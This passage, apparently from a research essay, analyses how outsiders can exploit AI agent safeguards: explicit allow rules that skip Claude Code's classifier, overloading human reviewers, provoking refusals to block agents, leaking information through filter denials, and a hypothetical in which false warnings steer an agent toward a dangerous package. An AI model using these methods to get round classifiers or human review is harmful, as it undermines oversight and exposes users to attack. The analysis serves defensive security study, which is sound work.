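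Urgent actions can run without approval from the language-model classifier. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code applies fixed deny and ask rules before the classifier, and *Claude Code Auto Mode* adds that an action matching an explicit allow rule runs immediately. An operator could use such a rule to let an agent revoke a leaked password while the classifier is overloaded. Anyone who can influence the agent can then trigger that action unchecked, so the action must do little damage when used at the wrong time. To guard against obvious misuse, Claude Code drops very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any command, when auto mode starts.

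Handing the decision to a person avoids both a permanent block and an unchecked action, but people are slow and attackers can overload them. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by pushing AI agents towards actions that need human review. No attacker caused Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut, but someone who can provoke refusals could create a backlog deliberately.

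### From blocking to steering

These studies show that outsiders can cause refusals and delays. None shows an outsider guiding an agent through several steps to a chosen harmful outcome only by provoking refusals, and there may be no published experiment that does.

Steering an agent takes much more precision than stopping it. The hostile controller in the earlier calculations sees every proposed action and refuses all but the ones it wants. Someone who plants text in advance usually can't see the proposals. The text in *From Shield to Target* slowed down checks on whatever the agent did next, which is enough to stop an agent but not to control which actions it takes.

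*Causality Laundering* (2026) considers a different way to exploit refusals over several steps. An outsider plants instructions in a tool's output, and the agent then tries an action that the filter denies. The denial can reveal information, such as the existence of a file the agent lacks permission to read, and the agent may pass this on to the attacker. In this attack, the planted instructions direct the agent, while the refusals only leak information.

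In Wan and colleagues' study, a driver following a self-driving car comes closer to steering it, because the driver can choose which lane change to prevent. In the simulation, the self-driving car missed its best route. The researchers point out that the driver could keep following and do the same on each new route, so the car might never arrive. But they demonstrated preventing only a single lane change, and keeping a car from arriving is easier than bringing it to a particular place.

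An outsider may be able to steer an agent with false warnings. Suppose an agent has to install one of three software packages, and an outsider can post comments on the pages of the two safe ones. If false warnings in those comments made the filter refuse both, only the dangerous package would be left. Xiao's results make such refusals plausible, since false warnings often stopped an agent from using a particular document. Whether the agent would then install the remaining package is untested, because Xiao's cautious instructions told the agents to stop and ask the user.
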